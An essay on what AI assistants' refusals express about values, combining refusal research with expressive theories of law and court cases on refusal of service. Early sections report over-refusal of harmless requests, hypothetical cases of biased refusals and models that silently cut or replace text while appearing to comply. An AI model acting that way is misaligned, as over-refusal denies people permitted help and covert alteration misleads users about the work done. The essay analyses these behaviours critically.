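# What an AI assistant's refusals communicate about its values

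## Refusals by AI assistants and the people they address

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. People use assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to draft letters, summarize reports, explain symptoms and write jokes. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. The company behind each assistant trains its model to refuse some requests. For example, an assistant should refuse to provide a precise recipe for methamphetamine or a mayor's personal phone number.

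People read meaning into an AI assistant's refusal. The person who receives it may conclude that the subject is shameful, or that the assistant has taken them for a criminal. Someone who sees it later may conclude that the company cares more about one group of people than another. Two fields have studied such conclusions for decades. Legal theorists ask what attitudes a statute or court ruling expresses. Linguists who work in pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond their words, ask how people refuse one another and what they lose by doing so. Applying either field's work to AI assistants first requires a clear definition of refusal.

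### Kinds of refusal

A refusal is a response that does not deliver what the person asked for, whether or not the assistant says so. For example, someone asks for the lyrics of a copyrighted song, and the assistant offers an analysis of the song's themes instead.

A refusal has to be identified by what a model does, not by what it says it is doing, because the two often differ. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of sixteen models and judged the replies only by whether they delivered what was requested. The models delivered all of it in 17% of cases and part of it in 4%. In 77% they sent a message that did not comply, and in the remaining 2% a safety filter returned an error. A refusal can also be silent. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat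 Wikipedia articles word for word and found that newer ones such as GPT-5 sometimes replaced or cut passages while appearing to comply. A person who doesn't check the reply against the original won't notice such a refusal, and so will draw no conclusions from it.

A partial refusal gives the person only some of what they asked for, or adds a disclaimer or rebuke. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written rules for its models, includes an example in which a user asks for a classified ad for a roommate in Brooklyn with the condition "No white people". The assistant writes the ad without the condition and explains that it would be discriminatory. Even a complete business plan for a tobacco company would be a partial refusal if it opened with a lecture about smoking.

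Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. For example, a user types "legal insider trading", the term for executives trading their own company's shares within the regulator's rules, and the assistant replies that insider trading is illegal and unethical. OpenAI lists that reply as a violation.

Researchers differ on which requests count as harmless and on what "over-refusal" means. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) judges harmlessness by the task alone. It treats translating a text or judging its sentiment as benign, so declining to do either is over-refusal, however ugly the text. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reserves the term for the top step of a five-step severity scale, where the assistant blocks far more than the request, scolds the asker or ends the conversation. This scale measures how the assistant refuses as much as whether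 it should have, so a curt "can't help" to a harmless question sits two steps lower, though it is still over-refusal in the ordinary sense of refusing a harmless request.

Over-refusal is fairly rare on tame material. Dai and colleagues tested models in the summer of 2025 using encyclopedia articles on 421 social issues, and overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. Most of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the article, but length doesn't seem to explain all of them. The model gave that reason for declining to repeat the article "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", yet it repeated longer text in more than 380 other instances.

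A bare refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that," gives no reason. Kinds of refusal can overlap. A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for and gets only that reply has received both an over-refusal and a bare refusal.

### Where refusals come from

Refusals have at least four sources, and the wording of a reply seldom settles which of them produced it.

The most basic method is training on ratings. As *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes it, the company first shows the model sample requests paired with ideal responses written by people or other models. Human reviewers or other models then rank pairs of possible responses to the same request, and the company adjusts the model toward the kind that ranks higher. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to a working bomb recipe, the model learns to decline. If they also prefer a stern refusal to a polite one,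 it learns to be stern, even if nobody at the company decided that it should be. Ratings can also discourage refusals. For harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* averages two scores, one from a model that rewards helpful answers and one from a model that penalizes refusals.

Written rules of conduct are another source, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which has been revised several times since the version of October 2025, and the document Anthropic calls a constitution. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model uses the constitution's principles during training to criticize and revise its own responses. But a written rule is weak evidence about any particular reply. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of sixteen models against their developers' published rules, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an average score of 84% on Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 an average of 79%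 on OpenAI's. Those models are now old, but OpenAI acknowledges that a gap remains between its rules and its models' behavior. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons, including that training lags behind new rules and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in new situations. An assistant's refusal may therefore result from its developer's rules or clearly violate them.

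A refusal can also come from the business that deploys the assistant. A shop or a bank can build a customer-service assistant on another company's model and add its own instructions. Under OpenAI's rules, these instructions take priority over the customer's wishes, and only OpenAI's own instructions take priority over them. If a shop has told the assistant not to grant refunds, the assistant's refusal reflects the shop's policy. The customer usually can't see the instruction, and OpenAI has the assistant keep its text private by default, but OpenAI forbids the assistant to apply it in a way that misleads people.

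Finally, filters are separate programs that check text for forbidden content and can block a request before the model answers. Dai and colleagues infer from earlier research that ChatGPT runs both the user's prompt and the model's reply through a filter, and shows the reply only if both pass. Such filters can be clumsy. OpenAI's flagged 2.4% of the Wikipedia articles, four in five of them for violence, including a biographical account of the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. On DeepSeek, a blocked request often produces only an error code and the words "Content Exists Risk". Li and colleagues call this kind of block in some ways "a maximally bare refusal", since the reply isn't even in the model's voice.

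An assistant also refuses some requests because it can't fulfill them, as when someone asks a text-only model for a picture. People learn little about its values from these refusals, provided it makes the reason clear.

### Training on harm alone

One simplified case is worth defining, because it isolates a question that real systems blur. Harm-only training decides whether to refuse by expected harm and sets no target for what the refusal conveys. Suppose that answering a request could lead to several bad outcomes. Multiply the probability of each outcome, *p*, by its severity, *h*, and add up the products:

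expected harm = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

The model learns to refuse when the total passes some threshold and to answer otherwise. This rule doesn't cover how a refusal is worded. "I can't help with that" and "You should be ashamed of asking" withhold the same information, so this kind of training doesn't favor either one.

No company in these sources trains a model this way. OpenAI says it has to balance empowering users and developers, preventing serious harm, and protecting its own "license to operate" from legal and reputational damage. It adds that no single method teaches all the behaviour it wants. Companies have also changed the form of refusals. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI adopted "safe completion", a style in which the assistant gives whatever safe help it can.

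OpenAI's rules also depart from the simplified case because some of them concern what a reply conveys. When the assistant declines to help with something illicit, it may mention consequences or suggest alternatives, but it must not be condescending or shame the user for asking. OpenAI also justifies some refusals by what helping would convey. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the assistant should give the answer, 4π/3 or about 4.2 cubic metres. If the user says that they are building the bomb and want to buy enough explosives, the assistant should refuse. The formula is in any school textbook, so withholding the answer prevents very little, and the refusal would be hard to justify by expected harm alone. OpenAI's stated reason is that helping someone who has announced such a purpose "would be an implicit endorsement" of it.

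### Three audiences

Users know why they made a request, which the assistant can only guess, so they quickly notice when the wording of a refusal implies that they had bad motives.

The named group is the people a request mentions, whether or not the asker is one of them. Most of them will never see the reply, and those who do may read it differently. When Dai and colleagues asked GPT-5 to repeat Wikipedia's article "Ethnic stereotype", it declined on the grounds that the text contained derogatory stereotypes about protected groups, and offered a neutral summary. A member of one of those groups might find this considerate. Another, who wanted to read about the prejudice that people like them have faced, might take it as a sign that the whole subject is unfit to discuss.

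Onlookers see a refusal second-hand, as a screenshot or a statistic. El Touny published screenshots of Microsoft's Copilot refusing to summarize an article and a report on the use of AI in the war in Gaza, citing blocked content, next to screenshots of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok providing summaries. El Touny concluded that the refusal felt more like censorship than protection, and suggested three explanations, including a block imposed by the developer and a filter for graphic material, but the screenshots don't show which is correct.

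Refusal rates are better evidence than single screenshots, but they can also mislead. Dai and colleagues run a public website that charts refusal rates by topic. In early September 2025, it showed GPT-5's rate for articles on abortion rising from 0% to 20% in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication. The researchers suggest a possible political explanation but admit that they can only speculate, and the whole increase came from two articles. Results also vary by chance, because a model can answer the same request differently from one attempt to the next. GPT-4.1 had not refused to repeat the article "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular monitoring. When the researchers repeated the request 100 times, it refused 75 times, so a single screenshot could have shown either result.

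### Three cases

Three invented cases show how differently these audiences can be placed. Each has a close relative in OpenAI's rules.

A user asks for a joke about one religious group and the assistant declines. The user changes only the name of the group and gets the joke. This appears to break OpenAI's rule on fairness, which the company illustrates with two identical proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, one by Mike and one by Maria, that must get the same score. But OpenAI does allow some unequal treatment. It has the assistant drop "No white people" from a roommate ad but write "No parents" as requested, because its rule against hateful content covers race and doesn't mention parenthood. The rule also covers religion, so this distinction can't justify treating two religious groups differently. Race and religion are protected traits, characteristics on which discrimination law forbids unequal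 treatment.

In the second case, a gay teenager asks how to tell whether a boy in his class likes him, and the assistant replies that it can't produce sexual content, though nothing in the question was sexual. OpenAI gives a similar example of what not to do, in which a user asks a biological question about intercourse and the assistant says it can't generate erotica. Companies do have reason to be cautious with young users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record special principles for users under 18, which include refusing sexualized roleplay, and a later clarification about relational interactions with teenagers. A model that applied such rules clumsily could produce this reply. The teenager is both the asker and a member of the group in question, and he may well suspect that a girl asking about the same boy would have got advice. If he is right, he may have suffered what legal theorists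 call an expressive harm, which means being treated according to a principle that expresses an inappropriate attitude toward him.

In the third case, a user asks for an essay arguing that a religious minority is subhuman. The assistant refuses and adds that the request is hateful and that the user ought to reflect on their prejudices. Hardly anyone would object to the refusal, but people will disagree about the rebuke. Members of the minority might be glad that the assistant took a side. The user might be a bigot, or might be a teacher collecting examples of propaganda for a class, and the assistant can't tell which. In OpenAI's recommended answer to a comparable request, for a list of reasons to put Christians into camps, the assistant says what it won't write and offers two other ways to approach the subject, without commenting on the user's character.

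The central question in all three cases is what each audience may reasonably conclude about the assistant's values. Surveys and experiments can show what people do conclude, but whether those conclusions are reasonable also depends on how the refusal came about and how much of that people could be expected to know. The teenager can't tell whether a filter reacted to a word, a rule for minors was wrongly applied, or the model has learned to treat gay relationships as indecent. He has only a one-sentence refusal, and can't compare it with a reply to a straight classmate.

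## How laws and official acts express attitudes

People who live under a law can often see what officials did to them but not why, and the official explanation may be incomplete or false. American judges have had to decide what attitudes laws express, especially in cases about race and religion. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the law professor Richard Pildes set out a general theory of how to do this in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000). They argue that governments, like individuals, ought to act in ways that express the right attitudes toward people, so a law can be wrong because of the attitude it expresses, even if it leaves nobody worse off.

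### Expression without intent

Anderson and Pildes hold that an act expresses a state of mind when it shows that state in a form people can recognize. A shrug can express indifference. A man who burns his draft card at an antiwar rally, where others are doing the same, expresses outrage at the draft.

An act can express a state of mind that didn't cause it. Musicians can play a sad piece without feeling sad, because the sadness is in the music. Legislators who feel no contempt for Black people might take away their right to vote only to please white constituents, and the law would still express contempt. A state of mind can also cause something that doesn't express it. Excitement sends some people with narcolepsy to sleep, but their sleep doesn't express excitement.

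A person can express an attitude without communicating it. To communicate it, she has to intend that others recognize the attitude, and that they do so by recognizing her intention. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her plan to get away with a stolen purse, but she doesn't want to communicate that plan. A law can also express an attitude that nobody intended to communicate.

Announcing an attitude can fail to express it. Anderson and Pildes imagine a well-meaning state that puts up signs saying that Jews are welcome at public toilets. The signs might express embarrassed unease by drawing attention to the visitors' religion. They also imagine a judge who tells a convict that his crime was horrific but lets him go unpunished, which would lead the public to conclude that the judge didn't mean what he said.

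### Attitudes and reasons

On this theory, an attitude toward a person is a set of dispositions to notice things about them, respond emotionally, deliberate and act. A loving parent who sees a toddler poke a key into an electrical outlet feels alarm, and so sees the danger as an urgent reason to step in. A father who never treats his daughter's interests as a reason to do anything doesn't love her, even if he tells her he does.

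To find the attitude behind an act, we have to ask what the person counted as a reason for it. If a woman doesn't visit her mother in hospital because she has a contagious illness, she is being considerate, but if she only wants to spare herself an unpleasant afternoon, she is being callous. Avoiding unpleasantness isn't wrong in itself, and it would be a perfectly good reason to turn off the television. She is callous because she treats her own discomfort as a good enough reason to neglect her mother.

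Anderson and Pildes give such principles a standard form: take, or do not take, goal *G* as a reason for doing act *A*. One such principle forbids a government from taking the subordination of a racial group as a reason for classifying people by race.

Consequences matter under the theory. Anyone who cares about people will care what happens to them, so indifference to consequences is itself a bad attitude. But the theory doesn't make good expression a goal to maximize, just as the rules of grammar don't require people to say as many correct sentences as they can.

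Institutions can have attitudes too, because they can accept some considerations as reasons and exclude others. Suppose every member of a neighbourhood association dislikes one resident, but the members agree to keep personal dislikes out of its decisions and invite him to the block party. The association is friendly to him even though none of its members is. Anderson and Pildes, drawing on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, hold that a group has an attitude when its members have jointly committed to expressing it as a body. Whether that definition fits a company and the AI model it trains is a separate question.

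### Expressive harm

A couple wake up to find a neighbour's empty beer bottles on their lawn. They have a mess to clean up whether a storm knocked over the neighbour's bin or the neighbour casually tossed the bottles there. But if the neighbour tossed them, the couple have also suffered an expressive harm, because the neighbour acted as if their interests didn't matter.

If the neighbour dumped the bottles in plain view to declare enmity, the harm is also communicative. Anderson and Pildes give such cases special importance because communication can change how people stand toward one another. They argue that segregation laws made Black Americans a stigmatized caste once everyone understood that the laws expressed contempt, whether or not Black citizens accepted that message. Withholding a message can also do damage when the situation calls for one. This helps explain why courts award token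 damages to acknowledge the wrong when the state has violated someone's constitutional rights but the person can't prove a loss.

Anderson and Pildes deny that expressive and ordinary harms can be added together on one scale. They think people should first make sure they are acting on the right attitudes and then, within that limit, look after everyone's other interests. This is hard to accept without qualification. If a slightly insulting question at a hospital's front desk reliably saved lives, most people would want the hospital to weigh the insult against the lives. Defenders could reply that a question asked for that reason expresses concern and so isn't an insult, but then the size of the benefit helps determine what the question expresses.

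### Public meaning

People can express attitudes they don't know they have. Anderson and Pildes give the example of a white hotel guest who hands his car keys to a Black man standing by the entrance. Despite the man's suit and briefcase, the guest assumes he is a valet because he is Black. The guest may sincerely say he meant no offence, but he has still insulted the man.

Anderson and Pildes accept the general principle that the reactions of the people affected by an act are evidence of what it means but don't settle it either. In *City of Memphis v. Greene* (1981), Black residents challenged a traffic barrier that closed off an all-white enclave to drivers who were mostly Black. Residents and expert witnesses testified to the insult and humiliation it caused, but the Supreme Court found no discriminatory purpose. Anderson and Pildes don't say whether that decision was right.

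Even a whole society can be wrong about what an act expresses. Not long ago, many Americans thought it respectful for men to compliment female colleagues on their looks. The argument is that these compliments were insulting even before most people saw them that way, because they broke the norms of professional conduct that men followed with one another and fitted a long practice of keeping women out of responsible positions.

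An act's meaning depends on how the act fits with a community's other practices, its history and its shared understandings. Anderson and Pildes call this public meaning. The person who did the act, the person it affected and the public at large may all be unaware of it, but the community must be able to recognize it if people examine their own conduct closely enough.

### One decision, several readings

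The philosopher Simon Blackburn sympathizes with much of this theory but doubts that an act usually has a single public meaning for anyone to find. Blackburn (2001), in *Group Minds and Expressive Harm*, borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Three editors will publish a paper only if it is original, important and scholarly. They vote as follows:

| Editor | Original? | Important? | Scholarly? | Publish? |
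|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose all three members of an editorial board vote to reject a paper about the philosopher Jacques Derrida. Its author might conclude that the board considers work on Derrida unimportant. A board with that view would have rejected the paper, but so would a board that thought it unoriginal or unscholarly. In fact, a majority of this board disagrees with each of these three criticisms.

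Blackburn therefore proposes a stricter test. Observers may attribute a belief or purpose to a group only if they cannot credibly explain what the group openly affirmed without it. Suppose a club bars everyone who lives south of the river, and the only notable difference between the two banks is that white people live to the north and Black people to the south. Race is then the only credible explanation, even if no member ever mentioned it, unless the club has some local function that would make an address relevant. A town council that allows Christmas displays on public land is a harder case, since it might only be continuing a popular tradition. Under this test, a single unexplained decision will rarely show the attitude behind it, though a pattern of decisions may.

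Blackburn also accuses Anderson and Pildes of contradicting themselves by saying that a group holds an attitude only when its members have openly and jointly accepted it, but that the group can be unaware of the attitude its acts express. The legal scholar Alan Strudler's *The Power of Expressive Theories of Law* (2001) answers with an imaginary legislature that sets up "separate but equal" schools for two races in the naive belief that this honours their different traditions. Its members feel no contempt for anyone, but given the country's history, reasonable people will see the law as racist. Strudler finds no contradiction, because the law shows that the legislators were careless and also has a racist public meaning that they failed to grasp.

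The two philosophers agree more than they seem to. Blackburn accepts that people can be at fault for what they failed to consider, such as teenagers who honk outside a friend's house at midnight without thinking of the neighbours, but he sees no need to attribute to them a hidden principle of disrespect. It likewise seems safer to call the legislature negligent than contemptuous, because negligence requires only evidence that it ignored something obvious, while contempt requires evidence about what its members had in mind.

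### A forbidden purpose with lawful effects

Anderson and Pildes believe that American courts already treat some expressive harms as violations in themselves. They cite *City of Richmond v. United States* (1975) as one of the clearest examples.

In 1970 the population of Richmond, Virginia, was 52% Black. The city annexed neighbouring land, and the Black share fell to 42%. Voters across the whole city had elected all nine council members, which makes it hard for a minority to win seats if people vote along racial lines. After the annexation the city switched to nine wards, four of them with large Black majorities. The Voting Rights Act forbade Richmond to make changes whose purpose or effect was to restrict the right to vote because of race.

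The U.S. Supreme Court held that the new system had no such effect, because it gave Black voters a fair share of power in the enlarged city. But it sent the case back to a lower court to examine the city's purpose. If Richmond had annexed the land to discriminate, and had no justifiable basis for it, the annexation would be unlawful "whatever its actual effect may have been or may be", even without proof that Black residents felt insulted.

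The case supports the theory less than it first appears to. The statute named purpose and effect separately, so the justices could condemn a bad purpose by relying on the text. They also told the lower court to consider whether Richmond now had sound, nonracial reasons to keep the land, which suggests that the annexation could have stood despite a racist origin. In 2000, just as Anderson and Pildes were about to publish, a 5–4 majority confined the ruling to annexations.

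In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), by contrast, the Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. *Putting Down*, an article on equal protection law, describes the closure as an objective insult because it implied that Black people were unfit to share a pool. On that view, the closure would have been an insult even if everyone had somewhere equally good to swim. The Court didn't consider the insult enough to strike down the closure.

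Suppose petrol is scarce, so a state lets half its drivers fill up one day and half the next. It could divide them by odd and even licence plates or, just as conveniently, by race. Both rules give everyone the same access to petrol, and neither ranks one group above another. Yet Anderson and Pildes are surely right that courts would strike down the racial rule. In their view, it expresses a picture of the public as divided by race, which the state has no good reason to promote.

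### Whether expression matters apart from its effects

The law professor Matthew Adler's critique, *Expressive theories of law: a skeptical overview* (2000), prompted their article. Adler points out that a utilitarian can agree that officials should choose their words carefully, because words affect how satisfied people are. On that view, the meaning of the words matters only through its effects. He also notes that Cass Sunstein, a prominent scholar who had earlier sympathized with expressive theories, had partly retreated. Some people object that tradable pollution permits treat nature as an ordinary commodity. Sunstein didn't think this was a good reason to reject the permits if they could save billions of dollars and protect the environment equally well.

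Anderson and Pildes replied that Adler had confused expression with communication. In *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism* (2000), Adler largely conceded that they had been arguing about different things. He had criticized only theories about the linguistic meaning of legal acts, and took no position on theories about the attitudes those acts manifest. So his original critique doesn't refute their theory. But Anderson and Pildes hadn't fully defended it. Andrew Koppelman, another law professor, quotes two scholars who complained that the pair had explained their approach without showing why expression should matter in its own right.

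In *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism* (2001), Koppelman tries to fill this gap with a story about a king named Rex. Rex stamps "BLACK" or "JEW" on the papers of his Black and Jewish subjects, fines them for walking in the parks and proclaims their inferiority. Everyone else in the kingdom thinks he is an idiot. A private fund repays the fines and compensates people for any distress, and nobody's reputation or self-respect suffers. Koppelman believes that the Black and Jewish subjects still have something to complain about.

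The king is an extreme case, but there were real parallels when Koppelman was writing. Some American states still had sodomy laws they didn't enforce, and Vermont gave same-sex couples the tangible benefits of marriage under another name.

He explains the wrong by a human need for recognition, an idea he takes from Rousseau and Hegel. People want and deserve respect, so an insult can wrong them even if it does no further damage. Thurgood Marshall, the first Black justice on the Supreme Court, liked to tell a story about tourists who wandered into the justices' private lift and took him for its operator. Marshall played along and enjoyed their confusion when they later realized who he was. He seems to have felt more pleasure than pain, but the tourists still had good reason to be embarrassed.

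Marshall's story is more persuasive than King Rex's. Readers know how much harm laws like Rex's have done in real countries, and that knowledge may affect their judgment even after the author rules out such harm. The tourists' embarrassment is easier to trust because it arose in ordinary life. But it doesn't prove that insult is wrong apart from its usual effects, and Koppelman admits he has only described the idea of recognition, not defended it.

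Blackburn thinks ordinary harms are enough to justify rules against official contempt. A speed limit exists to prevent injuries, but the police don't have to prove that a particular speeding driver put anyone at risk. Similarly, a rule against official contempt could exist because contempt tends to injure people's self-worth and standing, and courts could enforce it without looking for an injury each time. He calls this view, in which consequences justify the rules used to decide cases, indirect consequentialism. It would explain why Richmond's purpose could be unlawful whatever its effects, without treating expressive harm as a special category.

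Strudler, who calls this position rule utilitarianism, objects that the position itself expresses the wrong attitude. A consequentialist judge deciding whether to strike down a segregation law has to consider whether leaving the law in place, or following a general rule of upholding such laws, might reduce stigma in the long run. Strudler argues that merely taking that possibility seriously shows contempt for the people the law degrades.

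This is a good objection to a judge who calculates consequences, but it is less effective against Blackburn, whose judge only has to apply a rule against official contempt. The objection does apply to whoever writes the rule, since that person must consider what would happen without it. But Blackburn leaves open whether the deepest justification for equal respect lies in its consequences or in something else, such as natural rights. The remaining disagreement is about cases like King Rex's, where contempt does no damage and isn't likely to.

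### What legal messages do to attitudes

Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) followed 1,063 people before and after the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that legalized same-sex marriage nationwide. Afterwards, people thought that other Americans were more supportive of it, but their own opinions didn't change. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) compared states over time using a much larger set of survey responses. Antigay bias was already falling, and it fell about twice as fast in states that had legalized same-sex marriage themselves. In states where only the federal ruling changed the law, bias rose. The comparison can't rule out other causes, since the states that acted early differed in many ways from those that didn't. Still, it suggests that the same legal message can persuade some audiences and provoke a backlash in others.

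### Demeaning

Deborah Hellman, one of the two critics Koppelman quotes, has her own expressive theory. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), she argues that treating people differently because of some trait is wrong when it demeans them. To demean someone is to express, from a position of power over them, that they are less worthy of concern or respect. An employee who sneers at the chief executive is rude but probably lacks the power to demean her, whereas a chief executive can easily demean a cleaner by sneering.

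History affects what a distinction expresses. A teacher who seats pupils by race, unlike one who seats them by surname, probably demeans some of them even if every seat is equally good, because people have long used racial separation to mark Black people as inferior. For Hellman, the correct reading is the one people would reach under ideal conditions for judging the words, the speaker and the context, so neither the teacher's intentions nor the pupils' feelings settle the matter.

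This account is more precise than a general ban on bad attitudes, but it leaves those ideal conditions largely undefined. *Putting Down* offers a more practical test, under which an act is objectively insulting if someone who wanted to insult a person could do so that way. Tossing rubbish onto a neighbour's lawn clearly meets this test. Giving someone a bar of soap or speaking very slowly to them also meets it, though neither is always an insult. Identifying insults therefore still requires the context that the test was supposed to replace.

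A sceptic might also ask what right a demeaning act violates if it takes nothing from anyone and nobody notices it. But theories based on harm also face an awkward case. *Is Discrimination Harmful?*, forthcoming in *American Philosophical Quarterly*, considers murders motivated by prejudice. If the theory is that discrimination is wrong because it makes its victims worse off, its defenders have to explain how someone who no longer exists can be worse off, and that requires controversial metaphysics. A theory based on what the act means avoids this problem. This argument alone is unlikely to change many minds, though, because most people readily say that death harms its victims.

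### Refusals of service

A refusal of service is the closest legal parallel to an assistant's refusal. Public accommodation laws forbid hotels, restaurants, shops and other businesses open to the public from turning customers away because of protected traits. The federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion and national origin. Some states, including Colorado, add other traits, such as sexual orientation.

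Laws against racial discrimination by businesses have a practical purpose. In 1964 a Black family driving through the South might have had to go many miles to find a motel that would take them. The Senate committee that reported on the Civil Rights Act said the bill also aimed to end the "deprivation of personal dignity" that comes with such refusals. When the Supreme Court upheld the law that year in *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States*, Justice Arthur Goldberg quoted the committee's view that discrimination is not just a matter of dollars and cents, but also the humiliation of being told that one is unacceptable as a member of the public.

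The dignity rationale explains why a second motel across the road doesn't solve the problem. The family has lost ten minutes and will sleep just as well, but the first owner has still treated them as people unfit to stay there. In Anderson and Pildes's terms, the owner counted their race as a reason to refuse them a room. The law allows some refusals, such as a restaurant turning away a barefoot customer, because a dress code doesn't normally express a view about anyone's worth.

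### Refusing a person and refusing a message

Businesses also refuse to say things. A printer who won't print racist leaflets for anyone isn't discriminating against the customer who asked for them. Lawyers therefore distinguish between refusing a person and refusing a message, and a natural test is whether the business would sell the same thing to somebody else.

The distinction was clearest in a case from Northern Ireland. Gareth Lee, a gay man, ordered a cake from Ashers Baking Company with the words "Support Gay Marriage", and the Christian owners refused to make it. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously in their favour, because they would have refused that slogan to a straight customer too. The judges also decided that support for gay marriage was not so closely tied to being gay that refusing the slogan amounted to refusing gay customers, since people of every sexual orientation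 support gay marriage.

*Masterpiece Cakeshop v. Colorado Civil Rights Commission* (2018) was less clear. In 2012 Charlie Craig and David Mullins asked Jack Phillips, a baker near Denver, for a cake for their wedding reception. Phillips said he didn't make cakes for same-sex weddings, though he would sell them birthday cakes or cookies. The couple left without discussing a design. The state's civil rights commission ruled against Phillips. Yet state officials sided with three other bakers who refused to make cakes with religious messages against homosexuality for a customer named William Jack.

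The US Supreme Court ruled for Phillips by seven votes to two, on the narrow ground that the commission had been hostile to his religion. It didn't decide whether he had a right to refuse. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, warned that a broad right for businesses to refuse gay weddings could produce a "community-wide stigma".

Two of the justices who agreed with the result disagreed about the comparison. Elena Kagan argued that the other bakers wouldn't have made Jack's cakes for anyone, whereas Phillips refused Craig and Mullins a wedding cake that he would have made for a man and a woman. Neil Gorsuch replied that Phillips had also refused to make a cake celebrating a same-sex wedding, and would have refused that to anyone. He had apparently refused it to Craig's mother. The justices agreed on what Phillips had done but not on whether the product was "a wedding cake" or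 "a cake for a same-sex wedding", and asking whether he would sell the same product to someone else can't settle that.

Netta Barak-Corren (2021) tested what the Supreme Court's Masterpiece Cakeshop ruling conveyed to other businesses by sending wedding vendors inquiries from same-sex and opposite-sex couples before and after the decision. Vendors became less willing to serve the same-sex couples. The Court hadn't given them any new right to refuse, so they were probably responding to what they took the decision to mean.

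The Court did recognize such a right, for some services, in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). Lorie Smith, a website designer in Colorado, wanted to offer wedding websites but not to make them for same-sex couples, and sued before refusing anyone. She and the state agreed that she would work with gay clients on other projects, and that each website would be her own expression. Gorsuch, writing for the six-justice majority, held that Colorado couldn't force her to create a message she disagreed with. Sonia Sotomayor, joined by the other two dissenters, said that Smith was refusing people rather than a message, because she would deny a same-sex couple even a page with the same words as an opposite-sex couple's, apart from the names. Sotomayor warned that the majority's reasoning could also protect a designer who objected to interracial marriage.

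### Messages about who the customer is

The distinction fails when it is applied to the couple's names. A page that reads "Anna and Beth, 14 June" contains no argument for same-sex marriage. It carries that message only because of who is getting married, so nobody can reject the message and still give the couple their page. Sending a straight friend to order it wouldn't help, because the page would still be about the couple.

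Courts have had to consider whether opposition to conduct or a message can be separated from opposition to the people associated with it. The Supreme Court observed in 1993 that a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews, although it would formally apply to anyone who wore one. In 2010 the Court declined to separate a student club's objection to homosexual conduct from an objection to gay people. But in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), it let the organizers of a St Patrick's Day parade exclude a gay group's banner. The organizers said they had no objection to gay people marching with other groups. The banner's main message was that some Irish people were gay, so the organizers were excluding little more than a statement of who the marchers were. *Expressive Identity: Recuperating Dissent for Equality*, an article in a Harvard law journal, uses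 the term "expressive identity" for cases where people take a trait itself to convey a message.

In a later dispute, Phillips's bakery refused to make a cake when it would have sold an identical one to another customer. In 2017 Autumn Scardina, a transgender woman, ordered a pink cake with blue frosting and no words. The bakery was willing to make it until Scardina explained that the colours celebrated her transition. A Colorado appeals court ruled for Scardina in 2023, holding that the cake itself expressed nothing, but the state's supreme court threw the case out in 2024 on procedural grounds. Phillips maintained that he was refusing a message and would have refused it to anyone, though Scardina could reply that the only message was that she existed and was glad about it.

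Expressive theory helps to frame these disputes, but it can't resolve them on its own. In Anderson and Pildes's version, the question is whether a wish not to celebrate a same-sex wedding is an acceptable reason to refuse a couple something other couples can buy. They acknowledge that the answer has to come from values outside the theory, such as equal citizenship and religious toleration. On their account of public meaning, a baker's sincere statement that he objects only to the message doesn't settle what his refusal expresses, just as the hotel guest's good intentions didn't settle what he expressed. The couple can point to a long history of businesses turning gay people away, and the baker can cite his willingness to sell them birthday cakes.

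## Whose values a refusal expresses

Jack Phillips turned couples away in his own shop, so nobody had to ask whose refusal it was. An assistant's refusal could come from the model, its developer, the business that deployed it or a filter, and it isn't obvious that any of these has attitudes to express. Still, Anderson and Pildes's theory suggests a short argument that refusals do express attitudes:

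1. To express an attitude, an agent must act on a principle about what counts as a reason.
2. A trained assistant refuses by stable principles.
3. Observers can read those principles from its conduct.
4. So an assistant's refusals express attitudes.

The argument has a gap because its first premise gives a necessary condition for expressing an attitude, which may not be sufficient. Anderson and Pildes make the stronger claim the argument needs, that we can attribute attitudes to an agent as long as we can sensibly interpret its actions as resulting from reasons. Judges already do this when they work out the purpose of a statute.

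### Attitudes without a single mind

A language model's refusals can express its attitudes only if it has some, and whether it does depends partly on what attitudes are. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses two families of theory under which an AI system could have beliefs and desires. Dispositionalists hold that wanting something is, roughly, being disposed to act in ways that would get it. Interpretationists such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett hold that something has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent that has them. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) is more cautious about attributing beliefs to simple chatbots, but accepts that doing so becomes more legitimate as systems gain ways to consult the outside world. Many assistants can now search the web and run programs, so this caution applies less strongly to them.

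The theory of expression doesn't depend on settling this debate. A refusal could express contempt even if nothing inside the model resembles contempt, just as music can express sadness that no musician feels. But people who ask about an assistant's values usually want to know how it will treat them next time, and they can't predict that from expression of this kind.

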